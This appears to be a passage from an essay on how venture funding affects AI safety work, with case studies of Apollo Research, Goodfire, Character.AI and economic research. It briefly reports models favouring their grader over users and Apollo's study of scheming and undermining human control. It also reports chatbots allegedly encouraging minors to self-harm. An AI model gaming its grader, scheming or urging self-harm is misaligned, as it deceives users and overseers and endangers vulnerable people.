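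Commercial demand can support some safety work, because customers want models that follow instructions. Training models on human feedback began partly as alignment research and became one of the main reasons chatbots were useful enough to sell. The method made models better behaved, but it also helped start the commercial race.

AE Studio argues that so many people already work on capabilities that a few safety startups would make a negligible difference. In its survey of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers, about 70% disagreed that alignment research should be avoided whenever it might also advance capabilities. Researchers could reject this rule without thinking that commercial safety work is good on balance, and they have an obvious reason to reject it because it would forbid much of their own work.

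AE Studio seems to be right about acceleration but leaves out a larger danger, the loss of safety work. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 100,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety. A hundred of the safety researchers start a company and end up spending half their time on capabilities. This adds the equivalent of 50 people to capabilities research, an increase of 0.05%, and takes 50 away from safety, a loss of 5% that accounts for almost all the harm. But if investors' money lets the company grow to 300 people who still spend half their time on safety, safety research gains the equivalent of 50 people over its original level. A safety company can therefore move much of its effort to capabilities and still do more good than the nonprofit it replaced, as long as it grows enough to more than make up for the lost safety work.

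Goodfire was founded to understand other people's models, but it has shown some signs of drift since it raised money. It is investing more in training models and has offered selected customers "custom, interpretable, frontier models", a shift in the direction that sceptics predicted. Goodfire presents this as a safer way to build AI, and it may be. Its team has also grown, so its total output of safety research may still have increased.

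Apollo Research moved the other way, at least at first. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), published four months after Apollo changed its legal form, reports that its main research had shifted from testing today's models for scheming to studying whether and how scheming will arise in future ones, and that testing had become its second priority. Developers pay for tests of current models, so Apollo had prioritised the work with the weaker market. It had also opened an office in San Francisco and was hiring for both research and its monitoring product.

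This might be because Apollo keeps its product team separate from its researchers and donors fund some of its research, while Goodfire uses one platform for both research and customers. Apollo had also raised its first round very recently. A better test will come when Apollo's product needs more engineers and the company has to decide whether to take them from research.

Irregular shows little sign of having drifted in either direction, because it has sold security tests almost from the beginning. Its customers need to know what attackers could do with their models, so its commercial work and safety work largely overlap. This overlap is the best case for a for-profit safety company, but it covers only some of the risks from AI.

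### Selling to the companies under assessment

In November 2026 OpenAI gave four outside groups a place inside the company to assess its models and safeguards. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Three of them illustrate how different an assessor's finances can be:

| Assessor | Legal form | Financial ties to AI developers |
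|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | Accepts free use of models, but no money |
| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation | Normally charges developers for evaluations, but refuses their grants and investments |
| Goodfire | Public benefit corporation | Anthropic owns shares, and OpenAI has explored buying the company |

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) bars any fee that depends on the result of an evaluation, and removes staff from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the company concerned. These rules resemble those of an accounting firm and address the most obvious conflicts, but a customer can still hire a different evaluator next time. Accounting firms face the same problem, although listed companies must at least hire some auditor.

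Goodfire's position is more awkward because it is assessing OpenAI after OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5bn, and OpenAI's main rival owns part of Goodfire. An employee with 0.1% of Goodfire could receive up to about $5m from such a sale. OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts, and there is no evidence that money has affected Goodfire's work. Still, a reader would have reason to trust a favourable report from Goodfire less than the same report from a group with nothing to sell.

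The groups share the problem of limited access. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI admitted them voluntarily, but agrees that the arrangement falls short of the promise.

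Apollo Research planned to put six people inside OpenAI for four months. They would study whether training encourages models to undermine human control, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect it in the models' reasoning. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as essential the term that lets Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

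Apollo soon used that right. By early December it had said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that it might be unable to determine whether the models could act against users or whether safeguards would detect it, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The complaint is some evidence that a company can criticise a developer it partly depends on for business. Apollo and OpenAI have also published unflattering research together, including a finding that models can increasingly favour what their grader prefers over what users ask for as training continues.

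Neither Apollo, which earns revenue, nor METR, which takes donations, had a right to see more than OpenAI chose to show. A commercial assessor has an extra reason to accept an agreement that limits its access, because a famous customer helps it sell monitoring software elsewhere. A written right to publish those limits reduces the harm, because readers can then give the results less weight.

### Funds that try to soften the pressure

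Some investors have set up funds for safety companies in the hope of giving them better owners. They change different parts of the ordinary venture arrangement:

| Fund | What it changes | What may stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Juniper Ventures | Chooses companies that work to make AI safe and secure | The need for a profitable exit |
| Halcyon Futures | Combines a nonprofit that makes grants with a venture fund | The need for an exit from the companies it buys shares in |
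| Metaplanet | Is open-ended, so it has no date by which it must close | The wish for a good return |

Juniper's approach affects which companies get money more than what happens to them afterwards. It may fund a safety company that other investors would overlook, and its partners may understand why a research project matters. But if its own investors expect normal venture returns on the usual schedule, Juniper needs large exits as much as any other fund.

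Juniper has also invested alongside much bigger firms. It took part in Goodfire's first and third rounds, but Lightspeed and B Capital led those rounds and probably had more influence. Funds with a safety focus made up a larger share of the investors in Apollo's round. A sympathetic investor with a small stake can do little to protect a research programme if the others want to close it.

Halcyon can give a grant where buying shares would make no sense. For example, a team might need $500,000 to find out whether a new way of testing models works. With a grant, it can publish a negative result and stop. If the method works and has customers, the venture fund can then invest in a company. The early research is free from pressure to produce an exit, but that pressure returns when the company first sells shares. The prospect of later investment may also lead applicants to favour ideas that could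 become products.

Metaplanet, the investment firm that Jaan Tallinn co-founded, makes the largest change to timing because it is open-ended. An open-ended fund has no deadline for selling, so it can hold shares for twenty years, or for as long as the company covers its costs. Investors who triple their money in twenty years still earn less than 6% a year, about a third of the rate they would earn if it took seven, and only the fund's owners can decide to accept that lower return.

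Lower pressure from one fund also does little for safety work that has no buyer. AE Studio mentions two other tools that might help. One is a purchase guarantee, which is a promise to buy something before it exists. For example, a government could offer $10m to the first company whose test reliably detects scheming. This would work only if judges could tell whether a test was reliable, and for scheming they might not be able to.

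AE Studio's version of a windfall trust gives people at each safety startup a tiny share in the others. If a hundred companies each put 1% of their shares into a common pool, and one became worth $2bn while the rest failed, the pool would be worth $20m, or $200,000 for each team. That might persuade some founders to try a valuable long shot instead of a commercially safer product. Investors in the other 99 companies would get nothing from the pool, so they would still want each company to look for a large market.

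## Character.AI, its investors and its young users

Character.AI runs an app in which people chat with AI characters, such as historical figures, cartoon animals and invented friends. It reached more than 20 million monthly users, including many children, but always struggled to make a profit. Its investors reportedly sold their shares at a large gain in August 2024. Less than three months later, a mother filed the first lawsuit over a child's death, and the company went bankrupt in October 2026.

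### Growth before revenue

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character.AI in 2021 after working at Google on LaMDA, a conversational AI that Google chose not to release. In an April 2023 interview quoted in the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), Shazeer said that large companies worry about launching products that can say anything because they weigh the risks against the possible gains. He said a startup could move faster, and he wanted to "launch as fast as we can".

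Character.AI's website opened in September 2022. Six months later the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz led a $150m funding round that valued the company at $1bn. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) also describes the round. The company did not charge anyone until May 2023, when it launched its phone app and a $9.99 monthly subscription. Subscribers could skip the waiting room when the site was busy, and their characters remembered more.

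Few users paid for a subscription. Subscription revenue peaked at $2.8m a month, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which cites the chief executive's court declaration. At full price, that is about 280,000 subscribers, or 1.4% of 20 million users. Revenue from all sources never exceeded $5.3m a month, while computing alone cost $13.8m a month in 2024 and $10m a month in 2025.

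Users spent more than 2 billion minutes a month chatting, an average of about 100 minutes each. At 2025 costs, each minute used about half a cent of computing, so subscribers who chatted more cost the company more. Children who never paid brought in no subscription revenue. But a large, devoted audience could attract investors before it produced any profit, and from mid-2025 the company could also show that audience advertisements.

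### The payment from Google

In August 2024 Google took a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's language model and rehired both founders and some of their researchers, according to Potter Anderson (2024), a law firm that advised Google. The press reported at the time that Google paid about $2.7bn. Investors reportedly received about 2.5 times the 2023 share price, and Shazeer received hundreds of millions of dollars.

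At that price, the $150m invested in the 2023 round would have become $375m. This was slightly below the threefold return in the earlier fund example, but it came in under a year and a half, early in the life of a typical fund.

Google did not buy Character.AI, which kept its app, its users and any legal claims those users might bring. The remaining staff reportedly became its owners, with about $100m in cash, according to TBPN Digest (2025), a summary of a technology talk show.

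### Lawsuits and safety changes

Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, died by suicide in February 2024, five months before the Google deal. His mother sued that October. Fortune (2026) reports that he had sexualised conversations with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. In another case, a family alleged that a chatbot encouraged a 17-year-old to harm himself and suggested that killing his parents was a reasonable response to limits on his screen time.

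Character.AI introduced its main protections for minors over the following year:

| Date | Legal and political events | Changes for young users |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Setzer's mother sues | A pop-up about suicide prevention, limits on sensitive content, and a reminder after an hour of use |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue | A separate model for teenagers |
| March 2025 | Lawsuits continue | Weekly activity summaries for parents |
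| September to November 2025 | More families sue, and the Senate holds a hearing | An end to open-ended chat for under-18s, announced on 29 October and due by 24 November |

A mother told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that her son had lost 20 pounds, withdrawn from his family and cut his arm in front of her. She said she later discovered that Character.AI chatbots had exposed him to sexual exploitation for months.

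Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle lawsuits over harm to minors, including two teenagers' suicides, according to Law360's page on *A.F., on behalf of J.F. et al v. CHARACTER TECHNOLOGIES, INC*. The families' allegations therefore did not go to trial.

Kentucky sued the company and its founders the next day. The state alleges that children could get around the ban on open-ended chat by entering a false birthdate, and that a replacement feature, Stories, still showed under-18s explicit and violent material.

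### Bankruptcy and sale

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Koebler reports that it also acknowledged in court filings that the business would have been unsustainable even without the legal costs.

Character.AI's accounts show that from January to August 2026 it spent $56.1m on computing, about $7m a month, and another $19.7m on staff. It had cut costs by adapting models that other developers had released instead of building its own, but in August it was still losing $8m to $9m a month.

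In early December, a company called Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the app with a bid of more than $32m, Character.AI announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney, which had demanded a year earlier that Character.AI stop using its characters, agreed to pay $20m for certain legal claims and a licence to some of Character.AI's technology. Both sales needed court approval and together would raise about $52m, roughly 5% of the company's 2023 valuation and 2% of what Google reportedly paid.

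*Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the buyer belongs to a venture fund, Octave Fund I. The fund could triple its money if the app were ever worth about $96m, so it does not need the growth that a $1bn valuation required. A new owner could still loosen the protections for children.

In October, forty attorneys general argued that Character.AI's limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). A draft sale contract then omitted all nine conditions the states had requested, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. Character.AI has since said it will not transfer under-18s' accounts or data to the buyer.

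### How an early exit can weaken the case for safety

An investor who sells before a company's harms become known may never pay for them. Suppose a fund owns 15% of a startup that could introduce strict age checks. The checks would reduce the company's value by $20m because fewer people would sign up. They would also prevent lawsuits that would otherwise cost the company $100m three years later. Here is how the fund's choice would depend on its exit:

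| When the fund sells | Its share of the lost growth | Its share of the savings | Does it gain from the checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the lawsuits | $3m | $15m | Yes |
| Before them, to a buyer who overlooks the risk | $3m | Nothing | No |
| Before them, to a buyer who deducts the expected cost from the price | $3m | $15m | Yes |

In the second case, even a fund that predicted the lawsuits perfectly would lose $3m by supporting the checks, and it would have an extra reason to sell quickly. People harmed by a company can rarely recover money from shareholders who have already sold.

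The third case is the best answer to this worry, because a careful buyer investigates a company before paying for it. But Google wanted a licence and a group of researchers, and their value depended little on whether the app was safe for children. Google therefore had less reason to look closely than a company that planned to run the app. Families sued Google too, and it joined the settlements, so a buyer in a similar deal may now investigate more closely.

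Setzer died before the investors were paid, so in his case only the lawsuit came afterwards. No public evidence shows that the investors or Google knew of his death when they agreed the deal. The mechanism works even if they did not know, as long as they could expect to leave before the company had to pay for any harm.

This exit was also unusually quick, since venture investors commonly wait five years or more. The first lawsuit over a death came in October 2024, about two years after the website opened. If Character.AI's 2023 investors had waited the usual time, they would still have owned their shares then and would have had a strong financial reason to care about child safety. An early exit weakens that reason most when harm takes many years to appear or when victims struggle to prove what caused it.

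### Who decided to move fast

The Kentucky Attorney General alleges that Character.AI's founders, Shazeer and De Freitas, directed the app's design and release, and describes Shazeer as a majority shareholder. The state accuses them of putting "blitzscaling", a startup strategy of growing as fast as possible, ahead of children's safety. It also alleges that they launched the app before completing safety work they had endorsed in a Google research paper seven months earlier.

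Character.AI's website was already open when Andreessen Horowitz led a funding round, so that investment cannot explain the decision to launch. The complaint names no venture investor as a defendant. Investors may have privately pressed the founders for growth, but nobody outside the company has seen its board minutes. If Shazeer held a majority of the votes, investors would have needed to persuade him.

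Investors affected how large the app became. Their $150m would have covered about eleven months of computing at the 2024 rate. Without such funding, the company could not have offered free conversations to millions of people while it looked for a way to earn revenue. The investors chose to fund a fast launch, even if they did not help plan it.

Shazeer's explanation for leaving Google was that Google could lose customers and billions of dollars if a chatbot caused a scandal, while a new company had little to lose and much to gain. This reasoning also does not depend on investors, since a founder who had borrowed the money or supplied it himself would have faced much the same choice.

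The change of owners in 2024 offers a rough test of whether venture investors had been holding back safety work. If they had, the company should have improved once they left. TBPN Digest reports almost the opposite: Character.AI removed romantic chatbots from its homepage before the Google deal and was recommending sexualised ones again by October. The report is second-hand, and nobody appears to have confirmed it. If it is right, the prospect of a sale may have made the company more careful for a while, because a scandal could have scared off Google. The staff who owned the company after the deal had their own reason to want an audience, because they no longer had investors to cover its losses.

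### Whether liability changed the app

The timing in the table suggests that lawsuits made Character.AI act. It announced new protections as the first lawsuit became public, and a separate model for teenagers within days of the Texas lawsuit. By October 2026, a reporter who tested the app could not reproduce the harmful replies that Kentucky alleged (Oberoi, 2026, *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*). One reporter's tests could easily miss a rare failure, but the results are consistent with some improvement.

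The early changes may not have been enough. In its October 2026 filing, Kentucky alleged that chatbots had sometimes advised users to cut, starve or kill themselves (Horwitz, 2026, *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*). Oberoi dates the conversations to 2025, after the company had announced its first protections. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors only after another year of lawsuits. By then senators and state officials were also pressing it, so nobody can separate the effect of liability from that of political pressure.

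Character.AI made safety changes while it was also trying to save money. 404 Media describes new filters and age verification, but also many more advertisements and a new model that one user called "lobotomized". Users may have left because of the restrictions, the advertisements or the cheaper model, so the drop in quality does not show how much child safety alone cost the company.

Liability also has less effect on a company that is close to failure. Character.AI's creditors and claimants must now share whatever the sales raise after costs. Investors who left in 2024 have apparently kept their gains, so investors in the next startup have not yet seen others like them pay for this kind of harm.

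### Companies without venture investors

Google's refusal to release LaMDA is some evidence that a company without venture investors can be more careful. But Meta has no venture investors either, and Reuters revealed in August 2025 that its internal rules had allowed its chatbots to hold "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the rules document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them.

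Meta is a very profitable listed company whose founder controls most of the votes, so it did not need a venture fund's approval or a quick exit. But it earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, which rewards any product that holds people's attention. Character.AI turned to advertising only in mid-2025, after its venture investors had left. Meta had at least as much to lose from a scandal as Google did, so Shazeer's explanation for Google's caution does not fit Meta well.

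## What studies of venture capital and impact investing have found

Nobody can observe how Character.AI or SSI would have behaved with different owners. Economists partly get round this problem by comparing many companies, funds and lenders outside AI. They have measured patents, returns and loan sizes, but not safety work. Their results are still relevant to the crowding-out claim because they show whether investors' deadlines affect which ideas get funded and whether some investors will accept lower returns for a public purpose.

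### Venture capital and patents

Venture capital seems to stimulate a lot of invention relative to the amount invested. Kortum and Lerner (2000), in *Assessing the Contribution of Venture Capital to Innovation*, studied twenty US industries over three decades and found significantly more patenting where venture investment had increased. From 1983 to 1992, venture capital averaged less than 3% of what companies spent on research and development, but they estimate it may have accounted for 8% of industrial innovations. According to the innovation policy group SSTI, a dollar of venture capital appeared to be about three times as effective at stimulating patents as a dollar of corporate research.

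Investors may go where inventors are already busy, so Kortum and Lerner also used a 1979 change in US rules that let pension managers put a small part of their money into risky funds. The change increased the supply of venture capital for reasons that had little to do with any industry's inventions, and patenting still rose. Patents are an imperfect measure, though, because a startup may patent an idea to impress investors when a large company would have kept it secret.

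*Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation* (Lerner and Nanda, 2020) describes a later test, which found that companies performed better when a new airline route made it easier for their investors to visit. This supports the premise that investors can affect what happens inside a company, although in this case they seem to have helped.

More invention does not necessarily make AI safer. If venture money tripled capabilities research but only doubled safety research, safety research would fall further behind.

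### Ideas that investors can test quickly

Lerner and Nanda cite research finding that only 7% of firms that filed for a patent went on to raise venture capital. They argue that funds with a ten-year life prefer ideas whose prospects become clear quickly and cheaply. A software company can release a product and soon learn whether people want it, while a company with a new material may need years to find out.

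From December 1991 to September 2019, venture investments earned about 24% a year before fees in software, 17% in hardware, 13% in health care and 2% in clean technology. At those rates, $1m would grow over ten years to about $8.6m in software and $1.2m in clean technology.

Charles River Ventures is a venture capital firm that started in 1970. Its first fund backed an electric car, birth control for dogs and equipment for pig farms. By December 2019, about 90% of the firm's listed investments were in information technology.

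Biotechnology is an exception, because investors fund drug companies despite the long wait. Lerner and Nanda explain that the system of clinical trials, approval and reimbursement lets investors estimate what a drug will be worth if it passes. AI safety tools have no equivalent system. A law requiring developers' models to pass a recognised test for scheming might attract investors to work they now avoid.

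Lerner and Nanda also worry about how few investors make these decisions. The top 50 of the 985 venture investors active in the US in 2018 had raised half the money over the previous five years. Small funds depend on the large ones to pay for later rounds, so they have reason to avoid companies that the large funds would not back. Safety-minded funds such as Juniper face this problem too.

This evidence is descriptive, and Lerner and Nanda call their discussion of venture capital's limits speculative. Lerner has also been paid for advising venture firms. Low returns in clean technology might mean that ten-year funds suit the sector badly, or that those companies would have been poor businesses under any owner.

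Their third concern, which complicates the usual criticism of investors, is that venture firms have become less active supervisors, partly because the firms compete to offer founders friendly terms. The freedom investors gave Sutskever and Musk fits this pattern.

### How a fund's deadline affects its choices

Venture funds choose more mature companies as their closing dates approach. *Investor Horizon and the Life Cycle of Innovative Firms* (Barrot, 2014) examined investments by 3,435 funds from 1980 to 2010. On average, older funds picked companies that were 3.5 years older and had already completed 0.5 more funding rounds than those picked by funds in their first three years.

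Barrot also followed the same funds over time, so the pattern does not arise only because some managers prefer older companies. He did not find the pattern among corporate venture funds, or among evergreen funds, which reinvest their gains and have no fixed end. That makes a fund's deadline a more likely explanation than its age.

In the published version, Barrot (2017) also reports that companies chosen by funds with more time left increased their stock of patents significantly more than those chosen by funds with less time left. These companies may have been more inventive, or only at an earlier stage, when patent stocks grow fastest.

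This is good evidence that fund deadlines affect which companies get money, but much weaker evidence that investors change a company's research after they invest. If a fund with four years left never backs companies with slow projects, it has no need to press any of them to drop a slow safety project.

Barrot found that deadlines mattered less after share prices had risen unusually fast. This may partly explain why SSI's investors have been so patient during the AI boom. If so, they could lose patience when the market falls, even if nothing about SSI's research has changed.

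### Tolerance of early failure and reward for late success

In *Motivating Innovation* (2011), the economist Gustavo Manso asks how to pay someone who can either use a familiar method or try a new one. The new method looks worse at first, but trying it reveals whether it is better. Manso shows that the best contract for encouraging experiments tolerates early failure, and may even reward it, while paying well for later success.

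Suppose a research team has two years and a familiar method that succeeds half the time. A new method has a 40% chance of always working and a 60% chance of never working. If it fails in the first year, the team returns to the familiar method in the second:

| | Familiar method throughout | New method first |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success in year one | 50% | 40% |
| Chance of success in year two | 50% | 70% |
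| Average number of successes | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The new method is better over two years. But if the funder would stop paying after a failed first year, the team has a 60% chance of losing its funding with the new method, compared with 50% with the familiar one. A team that mainly wants to survive will choose the familiar method. A funder who guarantees both years and pays a bonus only for success in year two gives the team a reason to experiment. The guarantee alone would not, because the team would be paid the same with either method.

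In *Tolerance for Failure and Corporate Innovation* (2014), Tian and Wang measured a venture investor's tolerance for failure by how long it had kept funding companies that eventually failed. Among companies that later listed on the stock market, those with more tolerant investors were more innovative, as measured by their patents. The sample leaves out companies that never listed. Inventive founders may also seek out tolerant investors, which could explain the result. Tian and Wang ran several tests that made this explanation less likely, but they could not assign investors to companies at random.

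Grants can work in the same way. Barrot cites a study by Azoulay and colleagues, who found that scientists did more innovative research on grants that tolerated early failure and rewarded long-term success. The common forms of AI funding supply these two conditions to different degrees:

| Source of money | Tolerance of early failure | Reward for late success |
|---|---|---|
| One-year grant | Low, because the team must soon apply again | Small |
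| Long grant, reviewed at the end | High | Reputation and perhaps another grant |
| Ordinary venture fund | High for the fund as a whole, lower for a company that needs its next round | Very large |
| Open-ended investment fund | Potentially high, since no closing date forces a sale | Large |
| Shares in a community interest company | Depends on its investors' patience | Capped |

An open-ended fund comes closest to supplying both for a company with customers. For research that nobody will buy, a funder could combine a long grant with a prize or a purchase guarantee.

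Success in safety work is harder to reward than Manso's model allows for, because funders must first be able to recognise it. A new drug that cures patients produces visible results, but a safeguard against a rare disaster may work perfectly for ten years without anyone being able to tell. Forgiving failed experiments, such as a useless interpretability method, encourages research, but funders should not treat failed safeguards the same way, because forgiving a reckless release encourages more recklessness.

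### What changes when a company lists

Companies seem to do less original research after they go public. Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, compared companies that went public with others that applied and then withdrew. His data covered nearly 2,000 companies, according to Stanford GSB (2013), where he worked.

Companies that withdraw their applications to go public may have worse prospects than those that go ahead, so a simple comparison of the two groups would mislead. Bernstein therefore used movements in the Nasdaq share index during the two months after each company applied. A fall in the market leads some companies to withdraw, whatever the quality of their research. He compared companies that had applied in the same year but faced different market movements. As a check, he looked at market movements outside those two months and found no effect on later innovation.

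Listing on a stock exchange reduced the originality of a company's patents by about 40% over the next five years, measured by how often later patents cited them, but did not change the number of patents. The exact figure depends on the analysis, and Bernstein's 2011 draft put the fall at 50%.

Skilled inventors were also about 18% more likely to leave after a listing, and more likely to start new ventures, according to Dworin in an article for SSTI. But the listed companies hired new inventors and bought other companies. Purchased patents made up almost a third of their portfolios and were of higher quality than the patents they produced themselves after listing. So the companies did not necessarily become less innovative overall, though they relied more on other people's ideas.

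Bernstein finds some support for the explanation that managers of listed companies may avoid risky projects because they fear for their jobs. He also considers whether private companies do too much research, and whether new money lets a company concentrate on selling what it has already invented.

That explanation may apply less to Anthropic, where the founders hold a majority of the general vote and outside shareholders cannot easily remove them. The departure of inventors is a more direct concern. Employees who can sell their shares no longer have to stay to protect their savings. Some may leave to start competitors, while others may fund safety research or feel freer to criticise the company.

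The effect would also depend on the type of safety research. Research on controlling far more capable AI is slow and uncertain, like the original research that declined in Bernstein's sample. Routine pre-release tests are more like the conventional work that continued, and customers and regulators may ask for more of them after a company lists.

### Investors who accept lower returns

Some investors will give up part of their return for a public purpose. In *Impact investing*, Barber, Morse and Yasuda (2021) studied about 24,000 investments in 4,659 funds from 1995 to 2014. The 159 impact funds in the sample, which state both a financial and a social goal, earned 4.7 percentage points less a year than ordinary venture funds, after adjustment for industry, place and starting year.

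Because low returns might only reflect bad luck, Barber and colleagues estimated what each fund could have been expected to earn when it was raising money, then looked at which funds investors chose. The choices implied that investors would accept 2.5 to 3.7 percentage points less a year for an impact fund. If an ordinary fund returned 12% a year, $100m would become $311m in ten years. With a return 2.5 points lower, it would become $248m, and with one 3.7 points lower, $222m.

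The amount of return investors would give up varied by type of investor. Development organisations and foundations would give up roughly 3.4 to 6.2 percentage points. Banks and public pension funds, which often face political pressure to invest in local communities, would also accept lower returns. Investors whose legal duties restrict them to financial goals were less willing to do so.

The purpose of the fund also mattered, although the samples were small. Investors gave up the most return for funds focused on the environment, poverty relief, and businesses owned by women or minorities. There was no reliable evidence that they accepted lower returns for health or education funds. Barber and colleagues suggest that people pay more for what they see as a public good than for what could be profitable anyway. This creates a dilemma for AI safety companies, because arguing that safety is a huge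 market may attract ordinary investors but give others less reason to accept lower returns.

Kohl (2026), in *The Role of ESG Narratives and Mandatory ESG Fund Disclosure*, found a similar problem in how private impact funds market themselves. Funds that claimed a positive link between social goals and financial returns generally met their return targets but delivered less real impact than they should have. Compulsory disclosure encouraged managers to emphasise impact instead and to change their investments to match. A fund that promises both normal venture returns and safer AI therefore ought to publish evidence of what its companies have done for safety.

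Researchers disagree about how much return impact investors give up. Jeffers, Lyu and Posenau (2022), in *The Risk and Return of Impact Investing Funds*, collected cash flows from 94 impact funds and found that the funds moved less with the stock market than ordinary venture funds did. Share prices rose during the period, so funds with greater exposure to the market gained more. After adjusting for this, impact funds trailed the public market by 45 cents per dollar invested, and venture funds trailed it by 44 cents.

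On that measure, investors gave up almost nothing by choosing an impact fund over a venture fund. But Jeffers and colleagues deliberately left funds that openly aimed for below-market returns out of their main data source, so one would expect investors in the funds they studied to give up less.

Impact investors also appear to be more patient. In *What Do Impact Investors Do Differently?*, Cole, Jeng and colleagues found that these investors tolerate more risk and invest more often in new industries and disadvantaged areas. This comes closer to Manso's conditions than a short grant does, but it benefits the public only if the companies could not have raised money from ordinary investors.

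### Microfinance lenders that took on shareholders

Microfinance lenders make small loans to people banks have turned away. Many began as charities and later became companies with shareholders, so they are the closest large-scale parallel to OpenAI and Apollo Research. Critics feared that investors would push the lenders towards richer customers.

D'Espallier, Goedecke and colleagues (2016), in *From NGOs to banks*, followed 66 lenders before and after they converted. The lenders' interest income fell from 39.5% to 33.6% of the value of their loans, which suggests that borrowers paid less. The researchers attribute 3.9 points of that fall to the conversion and the rest to an existing trend. On a $200 loan, 3.9 points would save the borrower about $8 a year. The lenders also reached more customers, but their average loan size rose sharply, and the researchers could not rule out mission drift.

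A recent and much larger study, *Impact of the Increasing Adoption of a Commercial Approach on Microfinance Institutions*, had less favourable findings. It covers 2,102 lenders in 114 countries from 2002 to 2016. Commercial lenders were no more profitable than the others, but they had more borrowers and larger average loans, which the researchers interpret as mission drift. The lenders reported their own figures, though the researchers dropped the least reliable records.

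*Microfinance mission drift* found no drift in the industry as a whole, using data that rating agencies had gathered on 379 lenders in 74 countries from 2001 to 2008. This data is probably more reliable, but covers fewer lenders and stops earlier.

Part of the disagreement comes from using loan size to measure whom a lender serves. Suppose a charity lends $200 each to 1,000 poor people. After it converts, it keeps all of them and also lends $800 each to 500 better-off people. The average loan doubles to $400, although no poor customer has lost anything. The average would also have risen if the charity had dropped the poor borrowers to make room for the others.

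The same measurement problem arises when AI safety groups become companies, because the number of safety researchers can rise while their share of the staff falls. To detect harmful drift, a funder would need to know which safety projects had stopped, as well as how the mix of work had changed.

Microfinance also shows how aggressive growth can hurt the people an organisation exists to serve. In the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, commercial lenders expanded so aggressively that many customers took on too much debt, which led to a crisis in 2010. A local crisis like this may not show up in average results across thousands of lenders.

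### Companies owned by foundations

A foundation can own a company indefinitely, so it has no fund deadline. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk, and the Hershey Trust controls the US chocolate maker Hershey. Both companies also have outside investors, but Fried and Reiter argue that severe conflicts do not arise because the controlling owners' missions closely match what investors want.

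The match is close because these owners mainly use company profits to do good elsewhere. The Hershey Trust supports a school for children from poor families, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation pays for scientific research, so larger profits allow both to do more. A mission guardian at an AI company instead has to limit how the company makes its money, which lowers profits when it delays a dangerous model.

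The OpenAI Foundation has to both make grants and decide whether to stop a release, and stopping one could reduce its own future grants. The Novo Nordisk Foundation could face a milder version of this conflict if it wanted to make medicines cheaper for patients.

Other companies avoid the conflict by having no outside investors. Fried and Reiter's examples include Bosch, the engineering group, and Patagonia, the clothing company. These are mature businesses that can pay for their own growth, which a young AI developer cannot do.

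### The size and speed of AI funding

The largest AI companies now need more money than the sums in any of these studies. US venture firms managed about $450bn in total when Lerner and Nanda wrote in 2020, and Jeffers and colleagues put impact investing at $715bn worldwide. Anthropic alone has committed to spending about $900bn.

AI also changes faster than economists can measure. Bernstein needed five years of patents after each company applied to list its shares, so nobody could repeat his test on Anthropic before late 2031. Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI, which postponed its listing, would not show much because the two companies differ in too many other ways. Patents are also a poor measure of the work of companies that keep their most valuable methods secret.

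None of the studies measured rare harms to people outside the companies. If venture capital made 99 companies more productive and led one to release a catastrophically dangerous model, an average based on patents would still show an improvement.

The findings on impact investors apply best to small organisations. If investors accepted an annual return three percentage points lower on the $117bn that Anthropic expected to keep from its listing and private sale, they would give up about $3.5bn in the first year. The same concession on a $20m investment in a company that tests AI models would cost $600,000, which a single foundation could afford.

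## Whether investors or competitors limit safety work at AI firms

Competitors may limit an AI company's safety work more than its investors do. Whether a developer is owned by a venture fund, a charity or a large corporation, it can lose customers, staff and influence if it spends an extra six months testing a model and a rival does not. If competition is the main cause, changing the owners would make little difference, and it would be wrong to blame investors for crowding out safety work.

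*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes a race to the bottom in which all AI developers would be better off if they were all careful, but each can gain by being slightly less careful than the others. They could test one another's models, share computing power for safety work or agree to pause together. But they worry that US competition law would treat such agreements as collusion, since a joint pause is also an agreement to restrict output. A company cannot remove this legal obstacle by changing its investors. Anthropic has asked regulators to clarify what the law allows.

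### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned this argument into a small mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

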